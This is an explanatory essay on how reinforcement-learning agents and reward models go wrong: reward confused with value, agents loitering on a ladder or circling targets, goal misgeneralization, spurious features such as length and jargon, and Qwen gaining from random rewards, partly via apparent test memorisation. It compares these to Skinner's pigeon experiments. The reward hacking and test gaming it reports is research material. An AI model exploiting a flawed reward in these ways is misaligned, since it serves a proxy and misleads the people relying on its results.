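A reward model can mislead a policy even when nothing has changed since the raters gave their judgments. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to reach a key. One agent trained with a reward model instead of the game's score climbed to the top rung and stayed there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) attributes this to confusing reward with value. The top of the ladder has a high value because it leads to the key, but it earns no points. The reward model scored it as if being there were rewarding in itself.

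The ladder agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). In another of that paper's nine games, *Private Eye*, an agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, credits the ladder agent to an earlier paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), but that paper's seven Atari games did not include *Montezuma's Revenge*. The method for training the reward model did come from the earlier paper.

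### How a choice between clips becomes a reward

The method works like language-model training from human feedback, except that people compare video clips of an agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, instead of written responses. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a reward, r̂, and the difference between the two totals sets the predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(total r̂ in A − total r̂ in B)

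Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the pigeon model.

The formula assumes that people judge only what happens during the clip. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to do this, but the raters seem to have looked ahead anyway. In *Enduro*, a racing game, they tended to favor any progress toward passing other cars. This helped the agent do better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's real score.

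Suppose clip A ends with the player at the top of the ladder, clip B ends with the player at the bottom, and the player scores no points in either. Raters judging by points alone should choose each clip half the time. If they choose A 73 percent of the time because the player is closer to the key, the reward model can fit their choices only by giving A a total reward 1 higher than B's. The obvious way to do this is to reward being high on the ladder. The policy then receives reward for every time step it spends at the top, although the raters approved of the climb as a way to get the key.

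A reward for climbing would have stopped when the player stopped climbing. The reward model that Ibarz and colleagues used scored each moment from the last four screen images, without the agent's action, so its input contained little information about how the player had got there.

Raters' foresight probably doesn't explain the ladder agent. In most of the experiments, the rater was a program that picked whichever clip had earned more in the game. The stuck agents appear to come from a test in which Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. That reward model had apparently learned from the program's choices, which involved no foresight about the key. Ibarz and colleagues' explanation is that the reward model gives rewards at slightly the wrong moment. Each choice applies to a whole clip of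 25 steps, so a reward model can fit the choices fairly well even if it gives the reward for the key a second too early, while the player is still on the ladder.

Human raters caused similar failures in other runs. They preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits," where agents got stuck repeating useless movements. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. Confusing a step toward the goal with the goal itself can therefore come from raters who look ahead or from a reward model that is imprecise about timing.

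Ibarz and colleagues found that such failures lasted only when they stopped updating the reward model. If raters kept comparing new clips during training, they could mark down a loitering agent, and the reward model would learn from their judgments.

### Reward mixed with value

Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a blend of the true reward r and the value V*:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

Here β is the degree of conflation, which is above 0 and at most 1. V* is the total reward, beyond the long-run average, that the best policy would collect from a given state onward. The full definition also allows r̂ to be shifted or rescaled, since neither changes which policy is best.

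The example has three states. In the first, an agent that tries to move on has a small chance ε of reaching the middle state on each step. From the middle state, moving on always leads to the goal. The agent can stay in the first or middle state indefinitely, but the goal always leads back to the first state. The reward is 0 in the first state, −1 in the middle state, and a large value M at the goal.

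With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that pursues the goal spends an average of 100 steps in the first state, then one in the middle state and one at the goal. Each round of 102 steps earns −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. If a mistaken reward model gives the middle state +1 instead of −1, a full round scores 21, or about 0.21 per step, but an agent that stays in the middle state scores 1 per step. The policy with the best score therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this environment.

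A little conflation is enough to cause this. If the first state's value is set to 0, the middle state's value is about 18.6 and the goal's is about 19.8, so even a small share of V* adds a lot to the middle state. The table shows the effect of increasing β.

| Degree of conflation, β | Score of the middle state | Score per step, pursuing the goal | Score per step, staying in the middle | True reward per step of the better-scoring policy |
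|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.19 | −1.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.96 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 0.38 | 18.63 | −1.00 |

The change comes at β ≈ 0.06, when the middle state scores only about 0.2. Below that, conflation does no harm at all.

Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen at any degree of conflation, however small. If the goal's reward is large enough and the first state is hard enough to leave, the policy that maximizes r̂ stays in the middle. Their proof uses rather extreme values (for β = 0.1, a goal reward above 900), but the table shows that much milder values can be enough.

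The agent wouldn't stop at the middle state without the long wait in the first. With a score of +1 in the middle state, it would still pursue the goal if it could leave the first state in fewer than 19 steps on average. Marklund and colleagues conclude that conflation is most dangerous when an environment has both high rewards that the agent can't collect often and states of high value but low reward where it can remain.

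In their view, *Montezuma's Revenge* meets both conditions, because the agent can stand on the top rung indefinitely but can't complete the level again. The ladder agent discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward collected on every step forever was worth 100 times a single one. If the agent could earn nothing more after the key, standing on the rung would be better if each step there earned more than 1 percent of the key's reward.

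A second theorem describes how ordinary training produces conflation. Suppose raters compare single steps from the same starting state and judge each step by the value of the state it leads to. With unlimited data, fitting the standard formula then gives a reward equal to V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation. With longer clips, the learned reward is some mixture of reward and value. The raters in this theorem predict the future correctly, so the only mistake is treating their predictions as reward. Raters who are misled about outcomes cause a separate problem.

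The theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real reward models will rarely be an exact blend of r and V*. The ladder agent shows that something similar can happen in a more complicated environment, but not how often it does.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Designers often deliberately add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent rewarded only at the end may take very long to learn anything. Reward shaping can go wrong in the same way. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which an agent steering a bicycle got reward for moving closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination, collecting reward on each approach without ever arriving. In a later boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course drove in circles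 and hit the same ones repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds the following to the reward on each step:

γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

An agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back. Over a long run, the discounted additions are

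γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Every term cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best even if the potentials are badly wrong. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of addition can change the best policy in some environments.

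Using V* as the potential fixes the three-state example. Without discounting, the agent gains 18.6 when it enters the middle state and 1.2 when it goes on to the goal, and loses 19.8 when it returns to the first state. These add up to zero, so a full round still earns 19. An agent that stays in the middle gains nothing extra because its potential doesn't change. It still loses 1 per step.

If V is the potential, the added reward is the prediction error without its reward term. The critic in an actor-critic program therefore uses value in this safer form, as a difference between one moment and the next. The ladder agent's reward model, in effect, gave the agent the value itself as reward. A wrong potential, like a bad baseline, can slow learning without changing which policy is best.

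But the cancellation has to be nearly exact, and a learned reward model may not achieve that. Marklund and colleagues discuss work by Knox and coworkers on reward models that learn how much worse each action is than the best one available. A perfect model of this kind would leave the best policy unchanged, but in experiments with imperfect models, agents that maximized the learned reward did poorly.

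### Separating what raters want from what they expect

Potential-based shaping helps a designer who knows the true reward and wants to add hints. With human judgments, the true reward is what the designer is trying to find out. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose changing the formula that interprets the choices. Each clip's score becomes

total r in the clip + V(last state)

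The training procedure learns r and V separately from the same choices and trains the policy only on r. In chess, for example, people may prefer clips in which the opponent's queen is captured, because they expect the capture to help win the game. The new formula can attribute that preference to V, so that r rewards only winning.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so preferred quite different clips. The procedure still recovered nearly the same reward function from both. The typical error fell to 0.1 after about 15,000 choices, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the simulated people put more weight on the future, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because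 V then cancels out.

The method doesn't require raters to be right about the future, or even to think about it. If they judge only what the clip shows, V can be zero everywhere. But the simulated people chose by exactly the formula the procedure assumed, which real people may not do. The grid also had only 25 states, and learning its rewards took more than twice as many choices as Ibarz and colleagues collected for an Atari game.

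The new formula also might not have kept the ladder agent from getting stuck. It is designed to remove raters' expectations from the reward, but that agent's training data apparently came from a program, which has no expectations. If the reward model put the key's reward a second too early, separating r from V would not necessarily correct the timing. Continued feedback would address both causes, as long as the raters noticed the problem.

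### Agents that collect keys they do not need

An agent can also pursue a step toward the goal when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. It got a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for keys, but opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting.

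The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a different goal and gets little reward. The ladder agent failed differently, because it scored very well on the reward it was given. The key collector earned less of its training reward than it could have, though mainly because its detours delayed it in opening the chests.

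Training could not easily have distinguished the mistaken goal from the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the mistaken goal in a similar environment as a reward for keys as well as chests. An agent with this goal behaves much like one that pursues only chests in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but the difference is obvious in most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. The key-collecting agent thus behaved as if it were rewarded for keys because they were useful for opening chests, although its actual reward did not include them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because it came across them more often than it opened chests.

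The researchers looked for the source of such mistakes in a different game, *CoinRun*, by comparing what the actor and the critic had learned. In training, the coin that gave the reward was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The critic made a similar mistake, giving high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there.

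But the actor and the critic had not learned the same thing. The critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, and kept going right. An agent that sought whatever its critic valued most would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The critic had influenced the actor during training, but the trained actor followed a different rule.

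More recent work has tried to predict which goals an agent will carry into new environments. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze. Some agents had one goal, and others learned a second goal after the first. Brown and Young then tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent, and a single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing.

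Agents' choices generally depended more on shape than on color, and a preference learned in the first stage often persisted through the second, even when it no longer earned reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on black crosses would tend to learn little about black.

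This looks like blocking, in which a rat that already expects food from a light learns little about an added sound. The reason is probably similar, since an agent that already heads for crosses is collecting most of the reward and has little to gain from learning about color. Rescorla's work on conditioning partly inspired Brown and Young's model of their agents. Their agents learned in small, simple mazes, so the same pattern may not hold in larger systems.

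### How close this comes to sign-tracking

Like a sign-tracking rat, the ladder agent stays near something that normally comes before the reward. But the agent receives reward for every time step it spends on the rung, while the rat gets no food for biting the lever. If a trainer gave the rat a crumb for every second it spent at the lever, nobody would call it misbehavior for the rat to stay there.

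The rat resembles the reward model more than it resembles the agent. In the model of Lesaint and colleagues, a rat sign-tracks because it gives the lever the same value in every situation. A reward model that scores screen images likewise gives the top of the ladder the same score however long the agent has been standing there. But the rat values the lever less once food stops coming, while a frozen reward model's scores never change.

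The key collector is closer to the animals in one respect, because only chests ever earned it a reward. But it needed a key to open a chest, whereas a rat gets its food without touching the lever. The agent kept collecting keys after this had stopped being useful, which makes it more like the extensively trained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. The *CoinRun* result is also evidence against value attracting the agent directly, as it seems to attract a rat to the lever.

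Many sign-trackers and pigeons also persist while they are still learning, even though they lose food on trial after trial. The key collector did not learn during its test, so it could not correct itself. In *CoinRun*, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. Key collecting might fade just as easily if training included some mazes with too many keys.

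## Pigeons fed on a timer, and reward models that credit coincidences

The keys that the maze agent kept collecting had once been useful, but animals can also repeat behavior that has never affected the reward. Psychologists call this superstitious behavior. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner (1948) fed hungry pigeons on a timer and concluded that each bird was repeating whatever it had happened to be doing when food arrived. Later experiments suggest that the birds were mostly doing what pigeons do when they look for food. But reward models can make the mistake Skinner attributed to the pigeons, by crediting a feature that merely accompanied the behavior people preferred.

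### Skinner's eight pigeons

Skinner kept his pigeons at 75 percent of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds a feeder swung into place for 5 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed responses so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly on the count. One turned counterclockwise two or three times between meals. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads from side to side, and one made brushing movements toward the floor.

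In Skinner's account, a bird that happens to be turning when food arrives will turn more often. It is then more likely to be turning when the next food arrives, which strengthens the turning again. Short gaps between feedings should work best, because they leave less time for the bird to turn without being fed. Skinner found that 15-second gaps were much more effective than one-minute gaps, though an established response could survive longer gaps.

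One bird developed a sideways hop. After Skinner stopped the feeder, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped, and it began again when he restarted the feeder. After he stopped and restarted the feeder a second time, the bird began walking around the cage instead, and the hop never returned. One might expect this if chance determines which response the food strengthens.

Skinner compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to a bowler who twists an arm after releasing the ball. He drew these as analogies and did no experiments with people. He also acknowledged that the bowler's twist is not arbitrary, since it resembles a movement that would change the ball's direction if made before release.

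### What happens just before the food

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded behavior in more detail. They fed four pigeons for 2 seconds at a time, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, for more than 70 daily sessions. An observer pressed a different button for each kind of behavior to record when it occurred between feedings.

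Soon after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or moved along the wall, and these activities varied from bird to bird. All four eventually settled on pecking the wall around the feeder later in the interval, usually until the food came. Some of the rituals Skinner described may have been like the earlier activities. Food rarely followed those directly, so accidental pairing would not explain them.

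How the pecking began is an even bigger problem for Skinner's account. During the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening. Food followed this behavior more often than any other, so accidental reward should have strengthened it, but pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird didn't peck at all in its first seven sessions, then switched to pecking in the eighth. As with the first pecks in autoshaping, food could not have strengthened pecks that had not yet occurred.

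Pigeons peck at food, so Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the birds had begun to respond to the time when food was due as they would to food. They thought this principle, called stimulus substitution, described most of their results, but it did not explain why the birds aimed at the wall. Another researcher had also induced pigeons to peck a lit key by reducing electric shock after the key lit up, although it was unclear why shock should make a pigeon peck.

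### Tests of accidental reward

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested Skinner's explanation more directly in experiments with four pigeons each. Food usually came every 15 seconds, as in Skinner's study. The birds typically circled away from the feeder after eating, then returned to the wall that held it. There they stepped from side to side, bobbed and swung their heads, and bumped the wall with their breasts. The table compares the results of five experiments with those expected from accidental reward.

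| Procedure | Expected from accidental reward | What the pigeons did |
|---|---|---|
| Timed feeding only | Each bird develops its own habit | All four developed much the same behavior at the wall |
| Two birds first learn to peck the wall and two to turn, then timed feeding starts | The learned response persists, because food often follows it | The learned response declined and the usual wall behavior replaced it |
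| Twelve sessions without food, then timed feeding resumes | A new habit may develop | The same wall behavior returned |
| Staying near the feeder brings food | Wall behavior increases markedly | No consistent increase |
| Staying near the feeder cancels food | Wall behavior fails to develop | It developed in all four birds, then declined in three |

No single test is decisive. Chance could favor the same habit twice, and one bird already spent so much time at the wall that a reward could hardly have increased it. But together the results are hard to explain by accidental reward, because the same behavior kept appearing whether the experimenters had rewarded it, cancelled food when it occurred, or first taught the birds something else.

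The results also count against stimulus substitution, because most of the birds didn't peck the wall. Pecking became somewhat more common when Timberlake and Lucas used another breed or continued for 50 sessions, but it still wasn't the main behavior in most birds. They concluded that regular feeding triggers the pigeon's natural ways of searching for food, and that the surroundings influence which of these appear. When they moved the feeder to the middle of the floor, two of the four birds walked around it with their heads down, as pigeons do when they look for scattered grain. Timberlake had given the same kind of explanation for rats that chased a rolling ball bearing.

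### What remains of Skinner's account

Skinner stood by his observation. In *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and that a pigeon fed every 20 seconds would soon develop a "food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography." Timberlake and Lucas did not dispute that individual birds had recognizable styles, but they suspected that Skinner had focused on the differences between birds and overlooked what their movements had in common. He had also counted any response that increased, whenever it occurred between feedings.

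Reward still had some influence in their experiments. Cancelling food reduced the wall behavior in three birds, and the birds that had first learned to turn later moved around more than those that had learned to peck. Other researchers found that pigeons trained to peck a key for food kept pecking after the food no longer depended on it. Accidental reward might explain this, but so might the close connection between pecking and feeding. Accidental reward may therefore help maintain or modify a response, but it probably doesn't produce most of the behavior in the first place.

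### How a learner mistakes chance for cause

Any learner faces the credit-assignment problem of working out which of the many things that came before a reward produced it. Skinner's account assumes a crude solution, in which every pairing with food strengthens a response. Suppose a bird is turning at the end of 80 out of 100 intervals, and food comes every time. It gets 80 meals after turning and 20 after doing something else. Counting the meals makes turning look effective, but comparing how often food followed each behavior shows no advantage to turning.

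Even a learner that compares rates can go wrong if it has little evidence. Suppose actions A and B each bring a reward half the time, and the learner tries each one twice. The chance that their observed reward rates will differ by at least 0.5 is 63 percent. After ten tries of each, it is about 4 percent.

The learner may never get to ten. If B fails both times and A succeeds at least once, a learner that always takes the action with the higher average will never try B again, because A's average can fall but can't reach zero. With two tries of each action, 3 in 8 learners will permanently abandon one of them this way. This does no harm while the two are equally good. But if B actually succeeded 80 percent of the time, about 3 percent of learners would still abandon B. Trying the apparently worse action now and then would correct the mistake.

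Some researchers have rewarded language models at random, which is a close artificial counterpart to Skinner's timer. A reward model usually has a different version of the problem, because it has to infer from people's comparisons which features of the chosen answer made them prefer it. Chance associations fade as the number of comparisons grows, but others are a stable property of the data, and more comparisons from the same source will not remove them. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways these stable associations can arise. A surface feature such as length may itself predict which answer people choose, or it may tend to occur together with the qualities they want.

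### Robots that learned the wrong reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was an early systematic study of the problem. It used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program compared pairs of attempts using the true reward, so the comparisons contained no human bias. The researchers trained a small neural network on 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained a new policy on the network's scores.

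| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons (%) | Success of policy trained on learned reward (%) | Success of policy trained on true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6 | 10 | 83 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60 | 99 |
| Scratching | 92.8 | 1 | 97 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so the policies had not simply failed to learn.

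For example, in most of the feeding robot's training attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose we measure the spoon's position as its distance in front of the mouth, with negative numbers for points behind it. A reward that increases as this number falls is right about nearly every attempt in the data. But it also keeps increasing as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the person's head, which is where the policy learned to move it.

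In the training data for the reaching task, arms that moved fast did slightly better on average. The learned reward therefore increased slightly with speed, and the policy folded the arm and spun it much faster than in any training example. Removing speed and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching policy, but removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position was relevant and the reward model had learned the wrong relationship between that position and success.

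High accuracy was a poor guide to whether a reward model was safe to use. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the comparisons, some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5 percent. Hiding a relevant feature, the food, from the feeding robot's reward model cut the robot's success rate from 97 to 4 percent, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time, even though it could not observe the food either.

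These were small networks and simple tasks, so the success rates are weak evidence about current language models. The experiments do show that a model trained on perfectly consistent judgments can still credit the wrong feature if the data lacks cases that separate that feature from what matters.

### Length, lists and jargon

More recent studies have found similar mistakes in reward models for language. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether four reward models relied too heavily on length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one of these features while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of answers, with three judgments per pair. The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39 percent of pairs overall, and on more than half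 of those that tested jargon or vagueness.

Part of the explanation is in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer had list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. If a reward model attributed these preferences entirely to the features, the usual formula for converting preferences into scores would add about 0.64 points for a list and 0.18 for jargon. Even the smaller bonus would make the answer with jargon score higher whenever two answers were otherwise equal. A policy trained on these scores could then learn to use jargon all the time, even though people chose it only slightly more than half the time.

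In the rewritten pairs, the five features were on average weakly associated with the answers people rejected, but more strongly associated with the answers the reward models favored. Accidental credit would produce roughly this pattern if the features had accompanied good answers in training without making them good. The evidence is indirect, though, because the people who judged the rewritten answers may have differed from those who made the original comparisons. *RewardExplainer* (2026) found related tendencies in another reward model, including higher scores for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

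Correcting one of these biases can create the opposite one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using wrong answers, short correct answers and long correct answers. An older model favored long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, more often scored a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was long. All five also penalized hedging, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

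Fein and colleagues reduced the reward model's biases about length and hedging by finding a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to each feature and removing it. Biases toward flattery and toward the style of particular language models were harder to remove, perhaps because they are more entangled with other qualities.

Another approach is to change the data. Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in a surface feature, and label one the winner at random. They studied a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, using its own probabilities as an implied reward. The strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference in implied reward between the two answers. It is zero when the policy treats the answers as equal, and grows as the surface feature has more influence. Choosing the ties with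 the largest differences in implied reward reduced reliance on surface features about as much as a larger random selection did. But whoever makes the ties still has to know which features are superficial.

### Which pigeon explanation fits

A reward model's reliance on length or lists fits Skinner's explanation of his pigeons better than the one that replaced it. Skinner thought the pigeons kept turning or hopping because those movements had coincided with food, and a reward model learns to credit length or lists at least partly because they accompanied preferred answers. The main difference is that the pigeons' pairings were accidents that a longer record would have exposed, while many of the associations in preference data are real.

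Other biases look more like the pigeons' natural search for food, because they are present before the reward model is trained on any comparisons. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models based on either Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom," although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The original language models differed in the same way.

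Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The difference within each pair was largest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped shrinking. Roughly 100,000 comparisons were enough to substantially reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not between either and a third model family, Qwen. These tests mostly used one-word answers, so it is unclear how much the differences affect the scores of longer answers.

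A learner's prior dispositions may also affect which coincidences it picks up. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that neural networks learn a simple surface feature before a relevant but more complex one, if the simple feature is common and predictive enough.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found something similar in a policy. They trained a language model on factual questions, which usually called for a web search, and mathematics problems, which called for running code. Every factual question carried a label resembling a web index entry. When they later put the label on school mathematics problems, the model searched the web on 40 percent of them, compared with 1 percent without it. When the labels on the factual questions looked like computer code instead, they raised needless searches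 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The label had a large effect only when it suited the action, much as rats chased the ball bearing only when it moved like prey.

The association also had to be strong. Needless searching was clear when at least 80 percent of the training examples containing another search-related cue were paired with search, and it almost disappeared at 70 percent. Yang and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

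The needless searches are close to superstitious behavior in the original sense. The model could ignore the search results and still answer correctly, so rewarding correct answers did little to discourage them. When Yang and colleagues reduced the reward by 0.5 for each search or use of code that another language model judged unnecessary, the needless searches almost disappeared.

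## Language models trained on random rewards

Skinner's timer fed his pigeons regardless of what they did. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models in much the same way, flipping a coin to decide which answers to reward. One model's score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the same training rewarded correct answers.

The random rewards carried no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to score higher. Researchers disagree about whether it had learned a useful method or memorized the test, and about how random rewards brought this out.

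### Six kinds of reward

The model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra training in mathematics and scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Normally a correct final answer would earn a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, but Shao and colleagues changed the rule for giving the 1.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
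| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen at random eventually raised its score by 15 to 20 points, whether the chance of reward was as low as 0.1 percent or as high as 70 percent. Llama models and OLMo models (from the Allen Institute for AI) mostly gained nothing from random rewards, and some got worse. Random reward is therefore not a general way to improve a model, and the gain seems to depend on something particular to Qwen.

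Shao and colleagues found that Qwen wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9 percent of those answers and in about 28 percent of the others. (The paper also gives 35 percent for the others, but 28 fits the overall score.) During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code gradually rose to more than 90 percent.

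After 150 steps of this training, the score reached 65.0 percent. On problems where the model switched from words to code, its accuracy rose from 23.9 to 69.0 percent. This rise accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement. On problems where it used code both before and after, its accuracy fell by about 3 points.

Qwen's answers with code might have been correct more often only because the problems were easier, so Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose by 15 points without further training. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. Writing code therefore helps Qwen, but a model without that skill gains nothing from writing code more often.

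Code explains only part of the improvement. Rewarding a particular wrong answer raised MATH-500 scores about as much when answers containing code earned nothing. Even adding a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin to the prompt raised the untrained model's score from 49.4 to 68.8 percent, almost as much as random rewards did. The starting score clearly understated what the model could do.

Correct rewards seem to have taught the model something more. Its use of code rose at first, then fell as it got better at solving problems in words.

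### How one update can favor likely outputs

The training method was GRPO, with 16 answers to each problem. Each answer's advantage, A, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the coin rewards 8 of the 16, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the rewarded answers get A = +1 and the others get A = −1. Training then makes the tokens in the rewarded answers more likely and those in the others less likely. Because the coin flips don't depend on what the answers contain, they are as likely to push a token's probability up as down, and the average push is zero.

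A rule called clipping, which limits how far one round of training can change the model, upsets this balance. Shao and colleagues collected 1,024 answers at a time and used them in eight batches. By the time the model learned from the later batches, the earlier ones had already changed its probabilities. If R is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, GRPO maximizes

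min(R · A, clip(R, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

Here clip(R, 0.8, 1.2) means R, or the nearer limit if R is outside the range. Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.025, so R = 1.25. If the coin flip rewarded the answer containing the token (A = +1), the expression stays at 1.2 however much R rises, so the token gets no further push. If it didn't (A = −1), the token gets the full push downward. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average push is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. When R is below 0.8, the same reasoning gives +0.5, and between the limits the pushes cancel.

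Clipping therefore tends to return each token's probability to the range around its starting point. The width of that range depends on how likely the token was at the start.

| Probability when the model wrote the answer | Average push is upward below | Average push is downward above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the token that started at 0.85 never gets the downward push. The one that started at 0.02 gets it after a very small rise. Shao and colleagues suggest that over many updates this makes the model more likely to write what it already tended to write, which in Qwen's case includes code.

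The researchers tested this by removing clipping. The average probability of the model's tokens then stayed about the same instead of rising, and the score did not improve on average. But scores varied widely between the runs without clipping, and a few runs reached high scores by chance.

### Did the model remember the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. They gave the model the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems, and gave the right answer to 53.6 percent without having seen the full question. The corresponding figures for a Llama model were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. Qwen completed none of the problems on a test released after the model, and answered 2 percent correctly.

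These results are hard to explain unless the problems, or close copies, were in Qwen's training data. Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's coauthors, suggested in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that Qwen may have trained on the same problems with different numbers.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes, that Qwen could not have seen. They trained it on 700 of these and tested it on 300 others. Exact answers often had many decimals, so the correct reward varied from 0 to 1 according to how close the answer was. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding worse answers quickly ruined its performance.

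This rules out the idea that random rewards improve Qwen's mathematical ability in general, which is consistent with Shao and colleagues' own results. Random rewards added 10.2 points on a 2024 competition, but the gains from random and other faulty rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 competition, whose questions were written after the model's release.
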